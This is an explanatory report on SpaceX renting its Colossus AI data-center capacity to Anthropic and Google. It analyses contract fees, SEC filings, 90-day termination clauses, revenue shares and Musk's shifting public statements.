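# SpaceX's dependence on renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google

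## How SpaceX came to rent chips to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, rents a large part of its AI data centers to two AI competitors, Anthropic and Google. On 23 November 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the rent is about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December, and about $800 million a month from Google. The contracts can run until 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

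The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the matter and on internal messages. In *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, Kitson (2026) writes that the rentals have made the AI division SpaceX's main source of revenue. So SpaceX, which listed its shares only in June, now gets much of its revenue from two rivals, either of which could leave a few months after giving notice.

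### Compute, and why AI companies rent it

Compute is the industry's word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once and that Nvidia, the dominant maker, first sold for video games. Training a large model can require tens of thousands of GPUs for months. Running the finished model also takes GPUs, and more of them as more people use it. The chips sit in data centers, and since electricity is often the hardest thing to get, the industry measures a site's size in megawatts as well as in chips. A hundred megawatts is enough for about 75,000 homes, based on a comparison in The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026).

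Building a data center takes time and a great deal of money up front, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic was short of time. Its run rate, meaning current income projected over a year, had climbed from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and it did not have enough chips to meet demand, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. It had imposed tight caps on use and begun to charge by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic had bigger supply deals with Amazon, Google and others, but much of that capacity was not yet available. The chips it was getting through Google and the chip designer Broadcom would only start to arrive in 2027. SpaceX's chips were already running, and Anthropic was to get access to them "within the month", according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude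 and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Google is a more surprising customer than Anthropic, because it designs its own AI chips and is itself one of the largest providers of rented computing power. Google said it needed "bridge capacity" because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, had exceeded expectations. The backlog of its cloud business gives that some support. The Straits Times put it at more than $460 billion of work under contract but not yet booked as revenue, nearly double the figure a quarter earlier. Google also owns part of SpaceX. It held 6.11% at the end of 2025, and probably about 5% after SpaceX issued shares to buy xAI.

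### xAI, Grok and the merger

xAI is how SpaceX came to own AI data centers in the first place. Musk launched it in July 2023. He had co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015, then left its board and become one of its critics. The new company began with twelve people, Musk included, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, report that Musk gave its purpose as trying to understand the universe and called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

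xAI's main product is Grok, a chatbot that also generates images and video. Grok runs inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and competes with ChatGPT and Claude. By May 2026, Grok was in its fourth generation and xAI, like some of its rivals, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026).

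xAI first merged with X. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX then acquired the combined business, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk was chief executive of both companies. He presented the merger as a way to bring AI and rockets under one roof, and wanted above all to put data centers into orbit, where SpaceX could launch them itself.

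SpaceX had bought a company in poor shape. Six weeks after the merger, Musk said that xAI "was not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Only two of his eleven co-founders were still there, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). xAI had also failed to produce a coding tool to match Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

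xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are names for the same division. Musk declared xAI dissolved as a separate company in early May 2026, and it became SpaceXAI. By November it was called SpaceXSI.

### Colossus and Colossus II

xAI's great asset was its pair of data center sites around Memphis, Tennessee. It put up Colossus, the older one, in 2024 to train Grok, and did so in 122 days, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). By May 2026 Colossus held more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and supplied over 300 megawatts of capacity. The chips are a mix of ages. TechInformed lists H100s and H200s, which are older models, along with GB200s from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

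Colossus II is much larger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates the size of such sites from satellite and drone images, a model of their cooling equipment and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion in August, rising to 1,531 megawatts and $58 billion in the first quarter of 2027. It also estimates that the site could do the work of about 1.1 million H100 chips in August. Epoch AI believes that the site runs on fewer, more powerful chips, the Blackwell B200 and B300. To get electricity quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

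By August three companies were using Colossus II: SpaceX's own AI division, the coding startup Cursor, and Anthropic.

### What Musk had said about the two rivals

Before May 2026, Musk spoke publicly of beating other AI companies, and nothing he said suggested that he had built all this computing capacity to rent out. In August 2025 he wrote that Google had the "highest probability of being the leader" for now because it had the most compute and data, according to Investing.com's *Musk says Google has 'highest probability' of being AI leader for now* (2025). Ten days later he predicted that xAI would soon pass every company except Google, and then Google as well, as Deep News' *Musk Announces Open-Sourcing of Grok AI Model* (2025) reported. On 24 December he wrote that within five years xAI would have more AI compute than everyone else combined. In March 2026, with most of his co-founders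 gone, he was still saying that xAI would catch Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that year and then pull so far ahead that it would take a space telescope to see who was second.

These statements imply that the company with the most compute is the most likely to win the AI race. If Musk was right, then when he rents a GPU to Google or Anthropic, he strengthens a competitor as well as giving up the use of the chip.

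Musk was openly hostile toward Anthropic. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* collects his posts by date. In September 2025 he wrote that Anthropic had never had a chance of winning. In January 2026, after Anthropic had reportedly cut off xAI's access to Claude, he granted that it had "done something special with coding", but added that the cut-off was bad for its karma. His harshest attack came on 12 February, ten days after the merger, in reply to Anthropic's announcement that it had raised $30 billion. He wrote that its AI hated whites, Asians, heterosexuals and men, and added, "This is misanthropic and evil." Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* reproduces the post at length. In March he asked whether any company was more hypocritical.

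### The turn in May 2026

Less than three months after the "evil" post, Anthropic was renting Colossus from SpaceX. Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and that "no one set off my evil detector". He also said SpaceX could rent out Colossus because it had already moved its own training to Colossus II.

Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. On this view, Musk had more chips than Grok's users needed, and Anthropic had too few for its own users. Chkaiban told Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, that Musk would not want to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips unused.

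The two explanations are compatible, since moving the training would free the chips and weak demand for Grok would leave them free. But Musk's explanation doesn't account for SpaceX also renting out capacity at a site it was still using. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that its agreements with Anthropic also covered Colossus II, where it was training its next model, Grok 5, according to a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

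SpaceX's upcoming sale of shares to the public was probably another reason for the deals. The company lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Analysts told Roytburg that a famous AI customer would let Musk present SpaceX as a fourth cloud computing giant alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Investors were then paying about twice as much per dollar of expected profit for those three as for the aerospace companies Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

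In late May Musk called the rental of computing power short-term, said that SpaceX "might need it back at some point", and wrote that he would never give up on his ambitions in AI. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that in August an improved model, Grok 4.6, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used index of model ability and came just behind Anthropic's best. But on 10 July Musk had written that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", that it was the leader in AI, and that he would never cut it off in a way that hurt it badly.

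Musk had gone from calling Anthropic "evil" to praising it in twelve weeks, and he could presumably reverse himself again. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management gave the Anthropic deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He told Roytburg that the risk of it ending came less from the contract than from Musk, who "can change his mind".

### The filings and the dates

Most of the hard evidence about the contracts comes from documents that US securities law requires companies to publish. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks. Once listed, the company files quarterly reports, called 10-Qs, with unaudited accounts for the latest three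 months.

Anthropic announced the deal without giving a price, and Chkaiban estimated that it would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. SpaceX's S-1 later gave the fee as $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, but by then the agreements also covered capacity in Colossus II. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company, which is best known for rockets, under industry code 7370, the SEC's class for computer programming and data processing.

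The main events of 2026, in order:

- 6 May: Anthropic announces at its developer conference in San Francisco that it will use all the capacity of Colossus.
- 20 May: SpaceX publishes its S-1, which it had filed confidentially on 1 April. The basic terms of the Anthropic agreements become public, including the 90-day exit.
- 5 June: SpaceX discloses the Google deal, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, with the same 90-day exit.
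- 12 June: SpaceX goes public, a date that Banks (2026), in *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack*, records.
- May to October: SpaceX and Anthropic sign further agreements and amend them, and Anthropic's monthly bill grows to well over twice the original sum.
- By 20 November: Anthropic has filed for a share sale of its own. Its filings give the customer's account of the contracts, which IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) covered that day.
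- 23 November: The *New York Times* reports the latest monthly payments and Musk's admission to staff that SpaceX is behind its rivals in AI.

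## How much the two customers pay and what share of sales that is

At the full rate, Anthropic and Google will together pay SpaceX about $4 billion a month, or $48 billion a year. SpaceX hasn't yet booked revenue at anything close to that rate. In the third quarter of 2026, the latest for which it has filed accounts, Anthropic accounted for about a third of SpaceX's revenue, and the two customers together for less than half. Their combined share may pass half in early 2027, depending on how fast SpaceX's other sales grow and who one unnamed customer is.

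### Anthropic's fee

Anthropic's original fee was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June 2026 while SpaceX was still delivering capacity. The final prospectus of 12 June put that capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both Colossus sites. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the headline value of the June contract at $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion, depending on whether one counts the two reduced-fee months.

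Anthropic's bill then grew quickly. On 30 September, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported a total of up to $84.5 billion. The site later covered the contracts in 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元*. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its own S-1, which gave the total as up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay $3.1 billion a month from December under several agreements, nearly two and a half times the June fee.

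The $120.5 billion is a ceiling on what Anthropic will spend. Either side can end the agreements from early 2027, and even if neither does, the total is hard to reach by May 2029, when the original contract was due to end. At $3.1 billion a month, the 30 months from December 2026 to May 2029 come to $93 billion. The seven months before December add $8.75 billion if Anthropic paid the June fee throughout, or $21.7 billion if it somehow paid the full new fee from the start, so the most it could spend by May 2029 is about $115 billion. Either some of the agreements run longer than the June contract did, or Anthropic agreed to a ceiling it doesn't expect to reach. If it does spend the whole sum, Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the payments would end between late July and early December 2029.

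### Google's fee, and the $800 million figure

Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs and the CPUs, memory and other parts that go with them. That comes to $30.4 billion over the 33 months from October 2026 through June 2029, plus whatever Google paid at a reduced fee before October 2026. Google's fee per chip is more than twice what Anthropic agreed to in June.

In July, Fortune (2026) calculated that the two contracts, as they then stood, totaled about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025. On the current terms, they total $48 billion a year.

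The *New York Times* put Google's payment at roughly $800 million a month, and *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) repeats that figure. It is $120 million a month less than the figure in SpaceX's filing, and neither company has publicly explained the difference.

One possible explanation is in the contract, which required SpaceX to deliver the GPUs by 30 September. If it missed that date, Google could end the contract after a grace period or accept less capacity for a lower fee, according to WinBuzzer's *Google Taps SpaceX for $920M Monthly AI Compute Deal* (2026). If the fee fell in proportion to the number of GPUs, $800 million would pay for about 96,000. SpaceX may therefore have delivered about 14,000 too few, and Google may have accepted the lower fee. Alternatively, the newspaper's sources may have been describing a month in which SpaceX was still catching up,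 or giving a rough figure.

Later reporting doesn't settle whether Google pays $920 million or $800 million a month. 字母榜's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), a Chinese analysis from 30 November, puts the two customers' combined payments at about $4 billion a month by the end of the year. The total would be $4.02 billion if Google pays $920 million and $3.9 billion if it pays $800 million, and both round to $4 billion. The calculations below use $920 million because it comes from a filing. Using $800 million would lower the two customers' share of sales by less than one percentage point.

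### What SpaceX has booked so far

SpaceX's quarterly reports don't name Anthropic. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. SpaceX calls its largest buyer of computing power "Customer B". This customer accounted for 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. Third-quarter revenue was $14.575 billion, so about $5.03 billion of that came from Customer B, or $1.68 billion a month.

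On 29 October Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is SpaceX’s biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX didn't respond.

A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but SpaceX's own numbers make it almost certain that the customer is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that $1.68 billion a month falls between Anthropic's June and December fees, as expected while SpaceX is still adding capacity. The amount is also too large to be Google's, since Google would pay only $920 million a month even at its full fee.

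The timing also fits Anthropic, which signed in May. SpaceX disclosed that Customer B supplied 24.2% of its revenue over the first nine months of the year, which works out at about $6.55 billion. SpaceX's revenue from Customer B in the second quarter (about $1.52 billion) and third quarter ($5.03 billion) adds up to the same amount. That leaves nothing for January to March, so Customer B started paying in the second quarter.

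Total revenue roughly tripled from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to the third-quarter figure. Customer B accounts for $5.03 billion of the $9.88 billion increase, or just over half. A breakdown of the last two quarters gives an idea of where the rest came from. The segment figures are from Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Second-quarter connectivity revenue is the total minus the other segments.

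| Revenue, in billions of dollars | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer B | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Rest of the AI segment | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink, the satellite internet service) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Space (rockets and launches) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 7.8 | 14.6 | 6.8 |

In the second quarter, SpaceX booked $1.6 billion from renting out compute under cloud services agreements. Customer B accounted for $1.52 billion of that, or about 95%.

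By the third quarter the AI segment had more sources of income. 黄 (2026), in *SpaceX“神秘大客户”揭晓？*, attributes the segment's growth to the new cloud agreements, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, and wider use of Grok by businesses and consumers. SpaceX doesn't say how much each contributed, but Reflection AI, a developer of open-source models, agreed to pay $150 million a month from 1 July, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That would be $450 million of the quarter's revenue. Google was probably also paying its reduced fee that quarter.

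### Whether the two supply most of SpaceX's sales

According to 凤凰网's summary of the *New York Times* report of 23 November, SpaceX's AI division brings in more than half of the company's revenue. The division includes Grok, Cursor, X and the smaller compute customers, as well as the compute rented to Anthropic and Google. Several outlets have instead written that renting compute to Anthropic and Google brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. They include Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, and Faisal, who were both following the *Times* report.

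SpaceX's accounts support the claim about the division. The AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, or 52% of the total, up from about a third in the second quarter. So the newspaper almost certainly meant the third quarter, and the other outlets seem to have attributed the whole division's revenue to its two best-known customers.

Anthropic and Google alone supplied a smaller share of third-quarter revenue. Only two customers each supplied more than 10% that quarter, according to 杨. One was Anthropic. The other supplied 16.6% and is probably several US government agencies counted together. That customer can't be Google, because it had already supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, before Google signed its contract. Google therefore supplied less than 10%, and Google and Anthropic together supplied less than 44.5%.

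That was before either customer was paying in full. Google's full fee began in October, and Anthropic's should begin in December, which makes January to March 2027 the first quarter with both. A rough estimate for such a quarter goes like this:

1. Third-quarter revenue without Customer B was $14.58 billion minus $5.03 billion, or about $9.55 billion.
2. Three months of Anthropic's full fee come to $9.3 billion.
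3. Three months of Google's full fee come to $2.76 billion.
4. The two customers then pay $12.06 billion out of a total of $21.61 billion, which is 56%.

Anthropic alone would supply 43%.

This estimate assumes that a month's fee is also that month's revenue, which accounting rules don't always allow. It also counts some of Google's payments twice, because the $9.55 billion already includes what Google paid during its ramp-up in the third quarter, and step 3 adds the full fee to that. Google was below the 10% mark, so the overlap is less than $1.46 billion. Removing the full $1.46 billion would raise the two customers' share to 60%.

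The weakest assumption is that SpaceX's other sales stay flat. Revenue from everyone except Customer B rose 52%, from about $6.3 billion in the second quarter to $9.55 billion in the third. Some of that growth won't happen again, such as the boost from buying Cursor, but other sales need to grow only 26% from their third-quarter level over two quarters to match the $12.06 billion from Anthropic and Google.

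Musk wants SpaceX to reach a sales run rate of $100 billion a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic and Google would account for 48% of the company's $25 billion in quarterly sales.

| Assumption about a full-rate quarter | Other sales, in billions of dollars | Share of Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Other sales stay flat | 9.55 | 56% |
| Flat, and Google pays $800 million a month | 9.55 | 55% |
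| Flat, with the largest possible double count removed | 8.09 | 60% |
| Flat, plus a new customer at $1.11 billion a month | 12.88 | 48% |
| SpaceX reaches its $100 billion run rate | 12.94 | 48% |

The new customer in the table may be an existing one. On 10 September Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company had closed another hosting deal that month, worth $1.11 billion a month from 1 December. He didn't name the customer. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) and Insider Monkey's *SpaceX Says a Mystery AI Customer Adds $1.11 Billion a Month* both treat it as new. If they are right, SpaceX has a third tenant that pays more than Google, and Anthropic and Google's combined share of sales drops below half even if nothing else grows.

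But the customer could well be Anthropic, buying more computing power. The start date matches, since Anthropic expects the last of its capacity in December. SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years, and three years at $1.11 billion a month is $40 billion. Adding the roughly $45 billion from the June contract gives about $85 billion, close to the $84.5 billion total that Wallstreetcn reported for Anthropic less than three weeks after Johnsen spoke. A three-year contract starting on 1 December would also run to the end of November 2029, within the range Cape Fear Advisors calculated for the end of Anthropic's payments.

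This evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic could have got to $84.5 billion in some other way. The June fee and the September deal would add up to only $2.36 billion a month, so later changes would have to account for the other $740 million or so that Anthropic is due to pay. If the customer is Anthropic, though, the $1.11 billion is already part of the $3.1 billion, and including it in SpaceX's other sales would count it twice. The estimate would then go back to 56%, before allowing for sales that Starlink, Cursor and the rest add by early 2027, which would lower it.

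## How the 90-day exit works and how much revenue is committed

Anthropic and Google will pay SpaceX $48 billion a year for as long as their contracts last. Because of the 90-day exit, they have to pay only between $16 billion and $25 billion from December 2026 onward if both leave as early as they can. If both contracts run to their last month in 2029, that total rises to nearly $140 billion.

SpaceX has the same right to leave as its customers, so three months' notice from either side could end both SpaceX's rent from Anthropic and Anthropic's access to the chips.

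### From signing to exit

Google's contract is the simpler example, because SpaceX published its dates. An early exit would go like this:

1. **Ramp.** Google signed on 5 June 2026. Through September, while SpaceX was still delivering chips, Google paid a reduced fee.
2. **Non-cancelable period.** This includes the ramp and lasts until 31 December 2026. Google has owed the full fee since October, and neither company can use the 90-day exit yet.
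3. **Notice.** From 1 January 2027 either company can give notice. If neither does, the contract continues until June 2029.
4. **Final 90 days.** The contract stays in force, so SpaceX keeps supplying the chips and Google keeps paying for them.
5. **End.** If one company gives notice on 1 January, the contract ends on 1 April. SpaceX has its chips back and Google stops paying.

Leaving seems to cost nothing beyond the last 90 days of rent. SpaceX told regulators that either party to the Anthropic agreements could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nobody has published the contracts, so outsiders have to rely on the short descriptions in SpaceX's and Anthropic's filings.

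### How Anthropic's terms changed

Those descriptions changed twice between May and October. In the S-1 it published on 20 May, SpaceX described the exit in one sentence, which Willison reproduced: "The agreements may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice." SpaceX mentioned no initial period. The companies had signed on 3 May, so either could in theory have left by early August. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the exit the same day, but its headline figure assumed the deal would last three years.

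On 1 June SpaceX filed an amended S-1 in which the right to give notice began only "after the initial three-month period". This change moved the first possible notice to early August and the earliest exit to early November. The final prospectus of 12 June kept the same wording.

SpaceX became vaguer about the exit terms after it went public. In its August quarterly report, it wrote that its cloud agreements could end on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "generally, a number of months", including the ramp-up. It didn't name Anthropic.

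Anthropic described the current terms in its S-1 on 26 October. The non-cancelable periods in its separate agreements with SpaceX end in January 2027 and March 2027. After that, either party can cancel on 90 days' written notice. The notice period is unchanged, but both companies now have to wait much longer before they can use it.

| Contract and source | First possible notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
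| Anthropic, SpaceX's S-1 of 20 May | On signing, 3 May 2026 | Early August 2026 |
| Anthropic, SpaceX's amended S-1 of 1 June | Early August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Google, SpaceX's filing of 5 June | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| Anthropic, its own S-1 of 26 October, first agreement | January 2027 | Between 1 April and 1 May 2027 |
| Anthropic, its own S-1 of 26 October, second agreement | March 2027 | Between 30 May and 29 June 2027 |

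Neither company has explained the longer wait, but Anthropic's expansion is a likely reason. Anthropic kept ordering more capacity and expects the last of it in December, and SpaceX counts the ramp-up as part of the initial period. A customer that could leave while SpaceX was still installing the chips might never pay the full fee for them.

### Musk's "180 day lease"

On 28 May, between SpaceX's two versions of the clause, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to renting out Colossus for years, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported. He called the deal "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and that he had told Anthropic that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing power became very scarce.

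Musk's figure of 180 days didn't match the S-1 then on file, which gave a monthly fee through May 2029 and no minimum term. It roughly matches the amended version of 1 June, because three months plus 90 days from signing on 3 May ends on 1 November, 182 days later. So Musk probably meant the shortest time the deal could last.

Read literally, though, Musk's post describes 180 days followed by another 90 days of notice, which would have made the earliest exit late January 2027. The amended S-1 is more reliable, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a registration statement. Musk posted four days before SpaceX filed the amendment, so the contract probably always included the three-month period and SpaceX left it out of the first S-1. The companies could also have changed the contract between the two filings.

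The filings don't quite settle whether a company can give its 90 days' notice before the non-cancelable period ends. If it could, the shortest possible lease under the June terms would have been about three months. The figure of 180 days in Musk's post only makes sense if notice must come after that period ends. Cape Fear Advisors read Anthropic's October terms the same way.

The claim that SpaceX asked for the short term comes only from SpaceX. Its lawyers told the SEC on 1 June that the company had negotiated for the right to terminate, but SpaceX had a legal reason to stress this. Anthropic's other dealings give the claim some indirect support. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic has signed a twenty-year lease with the data center company TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts. So Anthropic doesn't avoid long commitments as a rule, although it may well have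 wanted to avoid one with Musk.

### Whether SpaceX met Google's deadline

Google, but not SpaceX, could also end the deal over late delivery. SpaceX had until 30 September 2026 to deliver the chips, plus a one-month grace period. If it was still short after that, Google could "immediately terminate", according to the filing as quoted by Virginia Business, or pay less for fewer chips.

The deadline probably mattered, because SpaceX doesn't seem to have had the chips ready when it signed. In July, Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that a company with 110,000 GPUs already running would have charged the full fee immediately. By waiting until October, SpaceX gave up as much as $2.76 billion for July through September. Google may also have needed time to move its work onto the new machines, but that alone wouldn't explain why it insisted on a delivery date and a right to end the agreement.

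SpaceX has not said publicly whether it met the deadline. Its third-quarter report came out on 22 October, about a week before the grace period ended. On 28 November, Musk wrote that "Google has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". Popa (2026), in *Musk says Google wants to rent more computing power from SpaceX*, added that Google was already paying $920 million a month, but that figure comes from the June filing and isn't evidence of what Google paid in November. Google had not responded to a request for comment.

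Google almost certainly didn't use its right to terminate, but it may have accepted fewer chips, which would fit the lower fee the *New York Times* reported.

The lack of any announcement from SpaceX is weak evidence about whether it missed the deadline. Cape Fear Advisors argued in July that a missed deadline would force SpaceX to notify the SEC, since companies must promptly report the end of a major contract or an important change to it. But SpaceX treats its compute contracts as ordinary business, which is generally exempt from that rule. By the end of October, it had published no such notice about Anthropic either, even though Anthropic's monthly bill had more than doubled, so it could also have kept quiet about a shortfall at Google.

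### What the customers still have to pay

Committed revenue is what SpaceX would receive if a customer gave notice on the first possible day. For Google, counting from 1 December 2026, it covers December plus the 90 days from 1 January, or about four months. At $920 million a month, that is $3.7 billion, about 13% of the $28.5 billion Google may pay over the 31 months from December 2026 through June 2029. At $800 million a month, the committed sum would be $3.2 billion.

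Anthropic's commitment can only be estimated as a range, partly because Anthropic gave the months in which its non-cancelable periods end, but not the days. Counting from the start of December, Anthropic could stop paying under the first agreement after about four months if the period ends on 1 January, or five if it ends on 31 January. Under the agreement whose period ends in March, it has to pay for six or seven months.

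Anthropic also hasn't said how the $3.1 billion a month divides between the agreements. The table shows what it would have to pay under different splits, assuming the full fee applies from 1 December.

| Monthly fee under the January and March agreements | Committed if the periods end on the first day of the month | Committed if they end on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion and nothing | $12.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
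| $1.85 billion and $1.25 billion | $14.9 billion | $18.0 billion |
| $1.55 billion each | $15.5 billion | $18.6 billion |
| $1.25 billion and $1.85 billion | $16.1 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Nothing and $3.1 billion | $18.6 billion | $21.7 billion |

The first and last rows are limits, since each agreement presumably covers part of the fee. The second and fourth rows rest on a guess that one agreement still covers the original $1.25 billion and the other covers everything added since. If the actual split falls within the range of the middle three rows, Anthropic has committed to between $15 billion and $19 billion.

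Anthropic's agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion in total, including what Anthropic has paid since May. SpaceX booked about $6.5 billion from Anthropic through September, and October and November probably added $3 billion to $6 billion. That leaves roughly $110 billion, of which Anthropic is committed to paying between 11% and 20%.

These sums shrink over time. The last non-cancelable period ends by the end of March 2027. After that, SpaceX can count on only the next 90 days of rent, which is about $12 billion if both customers are paying their full fees.

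SpaceX itself appears to count only committed revenue when it reports its contracts. The cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE, while the headline values of the Anthropic and Google deals added up to about $75 billion. The lower figure is close to what the two customers were bound to pay under the June terms:

- Anthropic had to pay until early November. SpaceX booked about $1.5 billion from it for May and June, and four more months at $1.25 billion make $6.5 billion in all.
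- Google had to pay the full fee from October through March, which is $5.5 billion.
- The remaining $2.1 billion could be Google's reduced fee before October, along with smaller customers.

This would fit US accounting rules, which generally treat a contract that either side can end without penalty as lasting only for the period in which both are bound. SpaceX's total backlog, including rocket launches and government work, was $47.5 billion at the end of June, which is too small to include the full value of the two compute contracts.

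Johnsen, the chief financial officer, described another deal in the same way on the August earnings call. According to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026), he said the company had contracted a further $6.7 billion of cloud revenue "over a six-month period", starting to ramp up in October. He didn't name the customer or say whether the contract could run longer. An initial three months plus 90 days' notice is about six months, so the $6.7 billion may be the committed part of a much longer agreement.

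### How take-or-pay contracts differ

Many suppliers of computing power insist on take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer owes the agreed sum for the whole term whether or not it uses the chips. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, has built its business mainly on multi-year contracts of this kind. If Google had signed one with SpaceX, all of the remaining $28.5 billion would be committed.

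Suppliers want committed payments mainly because they can borrow against them. Chips are expensive up front, and a bank will lend more readily if a creditworthy customer has to keep paying until the loan is due. CoreWeave has financed much of its growth this way.

SpaceX had less need of that because it raised about $85.7 billion by selling shares in June and another $25 billion by selling bonds. It ended the quarter with $100 billion in cash and securities. Investors lent it money based on the whole company, including Starlink. But the bonds have an average maturity of 11.7 years, far longer than the rent is guaranteed, and SpaceX has to pay interest on them whether or not Anthropic and Google stay.

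SpaceX has also signed a compute contract that is expensive to leave. In April it agreed to supply computing power to Cursor and took an option to buy the company. If SpaceX had dropped the option, it would have owed Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred service fees. The published terms of the Anthropic and Google contracts include no comparable payment.

### What each side gains from a short exit

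SpaceX can take back the chips it rents to Anthropic. It told investors in the amended S-1 that the structure of the deal allowed "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives". That option may matter less as SpaceX builds more data centers. Musk said in August that he expected to use only about 10% of the company's computing power to train Grok.

The exit also lets SpaceX raise its prices. Musk told analysts demand for computing power was growing by 200% a year or more, while the output of memory chips, currently the main bottleneck, was growing by about 20%. He concluded that prices would rise, and Johnsen said SpaceX was getting better terms with each agreement. If they are right, a price fixed until 2029 would soon be too low, and SpaceX could give notice and ask for more.

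Customers have the same power if prices fall. Google could give notice and offer to stay at a lower fee. The monthly fees are therefore likely to last only while they stay fairly close to the market price, or while moving would cost more than the difference. The headline values depend on one of these conditions holding until 2029.

The clause also lets Google and Anthropic rent chips now without having to keep paying once their own capacity arrives. Google called its deal "short-term" when announcing it, according to The Straits Times. In return, both accept that SpaceX may take the chips away. This is a bigger risk for Anthropic, which has far more of its computing at SpaceX and which Musk was calling "evil" in February. In July, Musk promised on X not to cut Anthropic off in a way that would hurt it badly, but nothing in the published terms obliges him to keep that promise. The longer non-cancelable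 periods give Anthropic firmer protection, but only until the spring of 2027.

SpaceX takes a financial risk in exchange for its flexibility. Johnsen said the company was recovering new spending on computing power in less than a year. Under the June terms, Anthropic was bound for only about six months and paid a reduced fee for the first two. If recovering the cost takes close to a year, SpaceX has to spend the money before it can be sure the customer will stay long enough to cover it.

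## Why SpaceX told regulators it does not depend on the contracts

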